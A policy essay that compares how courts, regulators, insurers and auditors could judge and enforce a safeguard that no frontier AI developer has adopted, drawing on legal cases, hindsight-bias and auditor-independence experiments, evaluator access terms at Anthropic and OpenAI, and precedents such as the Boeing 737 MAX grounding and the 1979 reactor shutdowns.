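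If the smaller accidents came only once in 500 years, the court would have to award $1 trillion in punitive damages for each. A developer worth $100 billion could not pay that, so the safeguard would save it only about $100 million a year in damages. Weil accepts that his scheme fails for risks that are unlikely to cause smaller accidents first.

A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. A commenter on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his article, raised this worry, and Weil agreed that it was a real problem. He would reserve punitive damages for cases in which the best way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. That is sensible, but it requires a court to know a good deal about how safeguards work.

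American law would have to change as well. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. A $10 billion penalty for an accident that did $100 million of damage would be a hundred times the ordinary damages. Weil also knows of no precedent for punishing a risk that never materialised. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) comes fairly close, since the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million penalty on $19,000 of actual damage partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim much more. But in 2007 the court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, who would include almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe.

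Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. Legislatures could also announce the changes before the first accident, whereas courts can't credibly say in advance how they will rule. He wants legislatures to require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow, so that even a developer that ignored the risk would have to convince an insurer to provide coverage.

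The scheme depends on juries being able to estimate a harm that didn't happen. Weil gives Filan the example of a system that has a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million a life, a figure Filan attributes to American regulators, the damages would be $81 billion. If another expert put the chance of extinction, which is the hardest number to estimate, at one in ten million, the damages would fall to $9 billion.

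Weil replies that juries needn't be precise, because developers will take roughly the right amount of care as long as juries' estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. A regulator deciding how strict to be would need a similar estimate, so the difficulty isn't unique to his scheme. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. But his reply works only if juries don't tend to err in one direction, and there is experimental evidence that they do.

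### How hindsight changes the verdict

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), 76 Stanford undergraduates individually judged the same precaution either before or after an accident. Each watched a slide show of about 30 minutes, voiced by actors, about a drawbridge built by the city of Duluth. Debris caught beneath the bridge could make the river flood. The precaution was to hire an operator to raise the bridge in winter, at $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so by Hand's formula the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

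One group of 25 decided at a planning hearing whether the city should hire an operator. The other 51 heard nearly identical testimony as jurors in a trial. In their version, the city had not hired an operator, the river had flooded a bakery, and its owner was suing the city. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it made the decision.

In the planning hearing, 24% of participants wanted to hire the operator, while 57% of jurors in the trial said the city should have done so. About half of the jurors were also warned about hindsight and told to think of other ways events might have turned out, but this made almost no difference. Of these jurors, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of the others.

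The sample was small, and the students did not deliberate as a jury would. A trial may also make people want to blame someone, regardless of how likely they think the harm was. Still, Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a later experiment in which 84 German judges showed a similar bias, so legal training doesn't seem to remove it.

Three-quarters of the people who decided in advance made the choice that most of the jurors later called negligent. Similarly, frontier developers might all reasonably decide that a precaution isn't worth its cost, and a jury might condemn that decision after a catastrophe because the danger then looks obvious. A verdict against a common practice is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than it appears.

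The experiment doesn't show that judging in advance is more accurate. Nobody knew the true chance of a flood, and Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that haven't yet occurred, so an official who considered the unadopted safeguard before any catastrophe might reject it. Some hindsight bias could even be useful when a developer can't pay for all the harm it might do, since exaggerated estimates of risk would partly make up for damages that are too low.

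### How long each judgment takes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or about one every three months. At that pace, a developer releases several models before most institutions reach a judgment.

| Judgment | Usual time | New models meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Limited audit | Weeks to a few months | One or fewer |
| Renewal of an insurance policy | One year | About 4 |
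| International standard | About three years | About 12 |
| American workplace safety rule | More than seven years | About 28 |
| Lawsuit, from filing to final judgment | Often several years, sometimes decades | 12 or more |

The figure for lawsuits comes from van der Merwe and colleagues. The figure for workplace rules is an average that Congress's audit office calculated for 1981 to 2010, and other agencies may write rules faster. Regulators can also use existing powers much more quickly than they can write new rules. For example, the European Commission could order interim measures within days of a serious incident.

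Delay matters most when the judgment is about a particular model. If a court ruled in 2029 on a model from 2026, the developer would probably have withdrawn it already. But a precaution may remain useful for many generations of models, so a finding that every developer needs it could still do a lot of good even if it came late. How long a rule stays useful also depends on how the agency writes it. In Lawfare, Friedman gives the example of a rule that requires audits only for models above a fixed size, and so misses smaller models that become dangerous. A rule requiring a particular precaution for any model that can help make a biological weapon would probably stay useful longer.

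Liability needs no updating of this kind, because a court asks what was reasonable when the developer acted. Liability can also influence developers long before any judgment, because the threat of years of litigation shapes what companies do, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. But Weil doubts that, if AI improves very quickly, early cases would get through the courts soon enough for developers to learn what to expect.

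The quickest judgments are also the least informed. An auditor can finish a limited audit before the next release, but mostly has to rely on what the company says. An insurer that reconsiders its terms every year will have learned little about catastrophes since the last renewal.

### Stopping a developer before anyone is hurt

Courts don't always have to wait for harm. A judge can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and a company that disobeys is in contempt of court. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close a chemical waste site in the village of Wilsonville and dig up the waste, although the waste had not yet injured anyone. The site lay above an abandoned coal mine, and experts had testified that the ground could sink and let the chemicals escape. The court held that it could act because a serious injury was highly probable.

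That condition would defeat most attempts to impose the unadopted safeguard. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about naval sonar's effect on whales, the US Supreme Court held that anyone seeking an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A 0.1% yearly chance is not likely in any ordinary sense, even if the harm would be $2 trillion. Hand's formula lets a very large harm make up for a low probability, but a low probability can defeat a request for an injunction however large the harm.

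A lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, shows how a court may treat a claim that a catastrophe is coming. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the collider because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The court dismissed the case without ruling on the physics, and in 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal, partly because the fear was too speculative to give anyone the right to sue. Physicists had good reasons to think the collider was safe, whereas a plaintiff suing an AI developer could cite warnings from the industry itself. That plaintiff would still have to show a credible threat of personal injury.

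An injunction becomes more realistic after a smaller accident. By then the plaintiff has suffered a real injury, the developer's records may show how it happened, and a judge might well think it likely to happen again. The judge could order the developer to adopt the safeguard as well as pay damages. An injunction would avoid the difficulty of calculating Weil's punitive damages, but it would depend just as much on a small accident happening first.

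Human extinction would leave no claimant and no court. A catastrophe that left survivors but destroyed the legal system would have the same effect on liability. In Shavell's formula, the chance of a successful lawsuit would be zero, so the threat of damages would give the developer no reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Its managers would still want to stay alive, but as Weil points out, their own deaths would not weigh on them as heavily as those of eight billion people should. Insurers would have no reason to charge for the risk either. The level of risk that triggers a judgment in advance would then matter more than the size of any award, and only a regulator or an auditor could set that level low enough to catch a one-in-a-thousand risk.

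## Who is independent of the developers

A regulator or auditor with the power to call a one-in-a-thousand risk unacceptable may still keep quiet if it would lose money, staff or access by speaking up. A developer's influence over a body that judges its safeguards depends on who chooses that body, who pays it, who controls its access to the evidence, who controls publication, and who can end the relationship.

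| | Courts | Regulators | Insurers | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the judge? | The court system, often at random | The government | The developer | Usually the developer |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, but each side pays its own experts | Mostly taxpayers | The developer | The developer or donors |
| Who controls access? | The court | The law in the EU; mostly the developer in the US | The developer | The developer |
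| Who controls publication? | The court | The regulator | The insurer, which rarely publishes anything | Often the developer, in part |
| Who can end the relationship? | The parties, by settling | The government or legislature | Either side, at renewal | Usually the developer |

Faulting the whole industry takes more independence than faulting one developer. An auditor that faults one developer may lose that client, but the client's rivals might be pleased. If the auditor faulted all five of its clients for not adopting the safeguard, each would face a bill of $300 million a year and have the same reason to look for another auditor.

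### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when firms choose and pay their auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant picked its auditor and negotiated the fee it paid. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator, which could order the plant to close. A plant that disliked its report could hire a different auditor the next year.

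*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system. The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funds evaluations of development programmes. The researchers put 233 plants under the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

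Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was over the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest only under the new one, so the system seems to have mattered more than the auditors' character. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

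The central pool would be the easiest part to copy for AI. If a thorough audit cost $5 million a year, five developers would need to contribute $25 million a year in total, which is trivial for companies of their size. Random assignment would achieve less, because there are so few qualified auditors. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an auditor that depends on a handful of developers would know that it will work with each of them again. Scarcity also gives auditors some power, since a developer that dropped METR would struggle to find an equally credible replacement.

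Repeating measurements works well for some questions about AI. For example, a second team could check whether a developer's filters were running on a given day. But no one can measure the yearly chance of catastrophe a second time, so there would be no true figure on which to base a bonus for accuracy. Gujarat also had a legal limit, so an honest auditor there only had to report a number, while an honest AI auditor would still need to know how much risk is too much.

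A central pool also would not stop auditors from hoping to work for the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, and standard terms that would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The field has few specialists, and waiting periods could temporarily exclude some of them, because many of those who understand frontier models learned about them at a developer.

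### The terms AI evaluators work under

METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report about two weeks apart, on quite different terms. For the October review, which covered misalignment, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments changed some wording and details of method but none of their conclusions. There is no reason to doubt this. But a developer with a veto could suppress every unfavourable review, so readers would see only favourable ones however dangerous its models were.

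For the November review, on automated research, Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it. In the companion assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic used this narrower power to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

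Anthropic made no cuts to the October review, which it could have suppressed, but it cut much of the evidence from METR's November assessment. This is probably because the October reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report. Evaluators who see more confidential information usually have more to leave out, and METR had much greater access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its assessment drew on eleven weeks inside the company by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews.

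Such redactions especially hinder an industry-wide finding. To show that no developer has a certain precaution, an evaluator has to describe what each developer does, which developers often want to keep from their rivals. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Developers reply that some of the evidence would also help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a weakness, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a safeguard is missing.

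In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company.

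Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week project in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It pays Transluce nothing beyond the cost of computing, equipment and desks. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

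| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the developer can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's November review | Extensive internal data | Redact non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Much of what employees can see | Require narrow redactions |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Request redactions and keep out results on internal-only models |

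The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because a developer's most capable model may be one it hasn't released. Apollo has a different restriction, and says it can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential.

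Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned it down. Still, an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

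Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has only about 35 employees, and by its own account some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

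METR's record is better than this suggests. Its critical May review led Anthropic to plan corrections. METR then released an updated review but told readers to rely on the original. It also disclosed that a member of its November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked this person's work.

The objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement may be the most important one, though Gyges gives it the least weight. Donors could replace the free computing, and METR could hire more people, but METR can't make Anthropic give it access. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny notes that METR acknowledged criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

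### Experts who work for one side

A developer can't choose its judge, cut the judge's salary or stop the court from publishing a decision. American federal judges hold their posts for life. Many state judges have to win elections, which makes them more vulnerable to outside influence. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), a coal company was appealing a $50 million verdict when its chief executive spent $3 million to help elect a judge to the court that would hear the appeal. The new judge voted for the company, and the US Supreme Court ruled that he should have stepped aside.

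Expert witnesses are less independent than judges, because each side hires its own. Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how dangerous certain sex offenders were. The researchers led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert met a lawyer who claimed to represent that side, and then all of them reviewed the same four case files.

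The experts scored the offenders on two standard scales. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The difference was up to 0.85 standard deviations on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which depends a good deal on the expert's judgment, and smaller on a scale that mostly counts facts such as previous convictions.

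Earlier evidence of this bias came mainly from real cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such evidence can't explain why experts favour their own side, because lawyers might hire people who already agree with them. Murrie and colleagues ruled this out by assigning experts to sides at random. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that experts may come to feel part of a team and overlook evidence against it. In a real lawsuit, the lawyers' selection would add to this pressure, so the total bias is probably larger than in the experiment.

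Whether the unadopted safeguard was feasible is a matter of judgment, so testimony about it would probably be as vulnerable to bias as scores on the checklist. Opposing biases might roughly cancel out if both sides could hire equally good experts, but plaintiffs may find this harder than developers do. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for a developer, hold shares in one or might want a job at one, and an expert who told a jury that the whole industry was careless would offend all of these possible employers.

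### Regulators and capture

Regulators may come to serve the industry they supervise instead of the public. Economists call this capture, and George Stigler gave the classic account of it in 1971. A strict rule can cost a few companies a lot of money while helping each member of the public only a little, so the companies lobby much harder. Officials may also hope for jobs in the industry or rely on it for information. None of this requires bribery, and an official may sincerely come to see problems as the companies do.

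The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator with strong legal powers can still come to depend on a company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, and they reported to it. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

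Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. A congressional investigation later obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure while working on the FAA's behalf.

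Boeing chose and paid the employees who checked its aircraft and controlled their careers, but the resulting certificate carried the FAA's authority. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees, but still allowed it to delegate the checks. There is a serious argument for delegation. The FAA's acting head had told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The EU's AI Office had only about 40 safety specialists in September, so it would have at least as strong a reason to let developers check themselves.

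AI regulators also answer to governments, which want other things from developers and face pressure over trade. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he believed discriminated against American technology companies. Most frontier developers are American, so the European Commission might start a trade dispute by recalling a model, and officials worried about car exports would want a say in the decision.

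Industrial policy can pull a regulator in the same direction. The Commission enforces the AI Act, but in February 2025 it also announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment in Europe. The US Commerce Department created CAISI that June and asked it both to test models and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. If CAISI found every American developer's safeguards inadequate, it would give foreign regulators an argument for the regulation it is supposed to resist.

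Governments are also customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government could switch suppliers if a regulator found one company's safeguards inadequate, but if the regulator found them all inadequate, there would be no supplier to switch to, and the government's own departments might lobby against the finding.

### Insurers and their own money

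An insurer has a reason to be lenient because a developer can leave when its policy ends. Critics cited by Trout have found insurers encouraging customers to hide information. At the prices insurers quoted to Trout, a $1 billion policy would cost $60 million to $100 million a year. If one insurer made the unadopted safeguard a condition of that policy, a developer could save $300 million a year, three to five times the premium, by moving to an insurer without the condition.

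Some firms have a further conflict because they help write the rules. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI products. It also arranges audits against the standard and sells insurance to companies that pass. If the standard were stricter, fewer companies would pass and the firm would have fewer policies to sell, a loss that an ordinary standards body doesn't face.

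The usual reply is that an insurer risks its own money. An auditor that wrongly approves a product generally keeps its fee, while an insurer has to pay the claims. This argument is strong for common losses, such as those from a chatbot giving customers wrong information, because a lax standard would soon lead to more claims and give the insurer a strong reason to tighten it. An insurer that also writes the standard could correct mistakes faster than a committee.

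The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. With a 0.1% yearly risk, an insurer that never looked at a developer's safeguards would have a 99% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. If it charged $100 million a year, it would have collected $1 billion in premiums by then, enough to pay the policy's full limit. The managers who sold the policy might have left long before anyone found out whether they had been right.

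An insurer can misjudge a risk even when its own money is at stake. Before the 2008 financial crisis, AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, and it misjudged the risk so badly that the US government committed about $182 billion to its rescue. A firm that arranges policies for a larger insurer in return for a commission may have even less money at stake. Before trusting such a firm's certificate, a customer or regulator should ask how much of a claim the firm itself would have to pay.

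## Whether a judgment against every developer can be enforced

An institution may be well informed and independent enough to fault every developer, yet still be unable to make them change. If a regulator suspends one careless developer's model, most of that developer's customers can move to a rival within days, but they have nowhere to go if the regulator suspends every developer's model for the same fault. Developers know this, so they may not believe a regulator would suspend all their models at once.

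Suppose that losing every frontier model would cost the public $1 billion a day, another invented figure. If five developers adopted the safeguard, the net gain would be $3.5 billion a year, so a four-day shutdown would cost more than the safeguard is worth in its first year. The shutdown would also remove the danger while it lasted, but at $2 billion of expected harm a year for each developer, that would save only about $27 million a day. If the developers would then adopt the safeguard for years, a regulator could justify a shutdown of a few days, but hardly one of several months.

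A general suspension also deters each developer less than being suspended alone, when it might lose its customers for good. If its rivals are suspended too, it loses revenue for a time but keeps its share of the market. The regulator could restore some of the pressure by letting each developer return as soon as it had the safeguard, because the first to comply would gain the others' customers.

The American government has already suspended one developer's models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available. The department lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to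 look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the weakness was narrow, that rival models could do the same things without a bypass, and that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a weak defence of the safeguards, since a flaw that every developer shares may still be serious. But the prospect of halting deployments would probably make the government hesitate to treat all developers the same way.

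### Grounding a plane and closing reactors

After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, more than 40 countries banned the plane within days (MIT Technology Review, *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*). Airlines took 393 aircraft out of service worldwide (Loyola University Chicago, *Grounding*). The FAA's acting head first said there was no basis for a ban, then ordered one a day later, citing new evidence from the wreckage that the two crashes might share a cause (The Regulatory Review, *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019).

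By then, banning the plane carried little risk for the FAA. Other regulators had already banned it, Boeing supported the ban, and airlines had plenty of other planes. Southwest, the largest American operator of the MAX, had 34 of them in a fleet of about 750. These conditions let the FAA keep the plane grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the design. Even then, each American airline needed FAA approval of its new pilot training before it could fly the plane again.

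The FAA acted against one manufacturer's model, so the case is closer to suspending a single AI developer than to suspending all of them. The FAA did stop a whole industry on 11 September 2001, when it ordered every civil aircraft in American airspace to land. It let flights resume two days later.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acted before anyone was hurt. On 13 March 1979 it ordered five reactors in the eastern United States to shut down within 48 hours because their pipes might not survive an earthquake. The NRC's *Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) traces the discovery to the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, where engineers rechecked some pipes after finding that a manufacturer's drawings gave the wrong weight for its valves. The newer computer program they used calculated much higher stresses than the original one had.

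The original program let forces in opposite directions cancel out. If an earthquake put loads of 3 and −4 on a pipe, the program recorded a load of 1. A cautious engineer would have added the sizes to get 7, or used a newer method, taking the square root of the sum of the squares, to get 5. NRC staff learned of the mistake on 8 March and issued the orders five days later.

The shutdowns were expensive. Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, warned of possible local power shortages, and utilities had to burn more oil during the Iranian oil crisis. Devanney, a critic of the agency, puts the extra demand at 180,000 barrels a day. The NRC could bear the criticism because the error was easy to demonstrate, the owners knew what they had to do to reopen, and about 65 other American reactors kept running.

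The NRC could also point to an accepted practice. In a letter defending the orders, it wrote that the method used at the five plants was out of line with "proven and generally accepted engineering practice". The NRC later acknowledged that it had no specific guidance on the point when it first reviewed the plants and that industry practice varied, which weakens this claim a little. Still, it was mostly holding five plants to a standard that others met. An official who demanded a safeguard that no AI developer had adopted could not cite other developers that already met the standard.

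An agency with the power to close a plant may not use it. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019) criticizes the NRC for letting two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California keep running with unresolved earthquake problems, although it had ordered other plants with similar problems to shut down. The group is a longstanding critic of the industry, but its comparison is a good reason not to assume that the NRC would always act as it did in 1979.

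### An experiment with inspections

Most enforcement is much less drastic than a shutdown. California's workplace safety agency used to select some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which let researchers measure the effects of those inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces the agency had inspected with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

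Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. These results are more convincing than most evidence on regulation because the firms were selected at random. Inspectors normally go where they expect trouble, which makes inspected firms look worse than the rest.

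The study can't show whether inspections prevent rare catastrophes. If 409 AI developers each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, they would cause about 4.1 in ten years, and a 9% reduction would cut that to 3.7. That difference would be too small to detect, and there are only a handful of developers. Fewer everyday injuries also don't mean that a disaster is less likely. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on minor injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken that record for evidence that its refineries were safe.

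The inspectors were also enforcing rules that many firms already followed. They rarely had to close a business, and this is the part that carries over best to AI. A regulator that can order a correction while the business stays open doesn't have to threaten to take the service away from the public.

### Damages, fines, refusals and bad audits

Courts mostly avoid the problem because a developer that pays damages can go on serving its customers. Continuing to serve them also makes the damages easy to absorb. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was a little over 1% of the $131 billion it had on hand a year later.

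A court that wanted to shut a developer down would face the same difficulty as a regulator. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbours of a cement plant near Albany asked New York's highest court to stop the plant's dust and vibration. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the permanent damage to the neighbours came to $185,000. The court let the plant stay open if the company paid them. It considered giving the company 18 months to find a solution, but every cement plant had the same problem, and the judges thought closing this one would be hard to justify if the whole industry had failed to solve it by then. A frontier developer without the safeguard would cite this case.

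Fines also leave the service running, so a regulator can credibly threaten to fine every developer. The EU caps fines for large companies at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A developer that cares only about money would adopt the safeguard if the expected fine exceeded $300 million a year.

| Yearly turnover | Largest fine | Yearly chance of that fine needed to justify the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
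| $10 billion | $300 million | 100% |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 20% |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | 10% |

The European Commission would therefore have to impose the maximum fine on a developer with $50 billion in turnover at least once every five years to make refusal unprofitable. That would be difficult for an office that has not yet announced a fine under these powers. Its power to restrict a model would deter a large developer more, if the developer believed the office would use it.

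Daily penalties can grow without such a limit. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill in Congress, as introduced in July. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, the penalty for one violation would equal the safeguard's yearly cost after 30 days. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. A time limit makes a suspension easier to threaten, because the public knows the suspension will end, but it also gives developers a reason to wait. The Secretary could not use this power to require the safeguard, because the bill, like Anthropic's draft bill, requires the risk to be imminent.

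An insurer's threat to refuse cover is credible, since the insurer gives up only a premium, but it has little effect where insurance is optional. Semafor reported that OpenAI, which has considered self-insuring, had raised $60 billion from investors by October 2025, which is 200 times the highest figure for its insurance cover. Business customers often insist that a supplier be insured, but if insurers refused every frontier developer, those customers would have to drop the condition or do without the models. Self-insurance has one advantage for safety, because a developer that bears its own losses has no moral hazard. But the catastrophe that produced the claims could also wipe out the developer's money.

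Auditors depend even more on how other people respond to their opinions. A company that gets an adverse opinion when its rivals get clean ones may lose customers to them. If every developer got an adverse opinion, customers who cared about it would have no better supplier to choose.

### Moving abroad, federal pre-emption and national security

The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, as Stan notes, so a developer cannot escape them by moving its headquarters. It can leave the European market. Leaving would punish the developer but do little to protect Europeans from the worst outcomes, since someone in another country could still use a model to design a pathogen that reaches them. Developers can also train and use models internally outside the EU without putting them on the EU market. No regulator can recall a model whose weights people have already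 downloaded.

Cornelißen advises European project managers to rehearse switching to a second supplier or a self-hosted model once, in case their model is withdrawn, though they need not have the alternative fully built. This is sensible advice if the Commission acts against one developer. If it acted against all of them, only the self-hosted model would help, and the order could push users towards models with weaker safeguards than those of the models withdrawn.

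In the United States, developers may hope that federal law will override state law (pre-emption). At the start of December 2026, no federal statute did this for frontier AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts since then: an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, a White House framework in March, and a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July.

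The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to pre-empt state law in this way. Its case against the executive order is strong, since a president can't cancel a state's law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. But pressure can lead a state to weaken its law even without pre-emption. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

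The bill to watch now is the FRONTIER Act, whose July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, called instead for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. SB 53 can't require the safeguard, but a future California standard could, and a federal law without such a floor might forbid that standard. Both versions leave generally applicable law alone, so people could still sue for negligence.

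National security exemptions are harder to close, because governments have real reasons to keep some national security work away from regulators. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful federal activity". Under such exemptions, a developer whose public service was suspended might keep running its most capable model for the military without the safeguard. A government that relied on that model would also have less reason to care how long the suspension lasted.

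### Requirements short of a shutdown

The best American precedent for a demand that a whole industry could not yet meet is the Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress told carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by 1975. The manufacturers said they couldn't, and asked for another year. The Environmental Protection Agency refused, but in 1973 a federal appeals court ordered it to reconsider, partly because of the economic damage if a major manufacturer had to stop production. The agency then granted the extra year but set interim limits strict enough that most new American cars in 1975 had catalytic converters. Congress put off the full cuts until the early 1980s.

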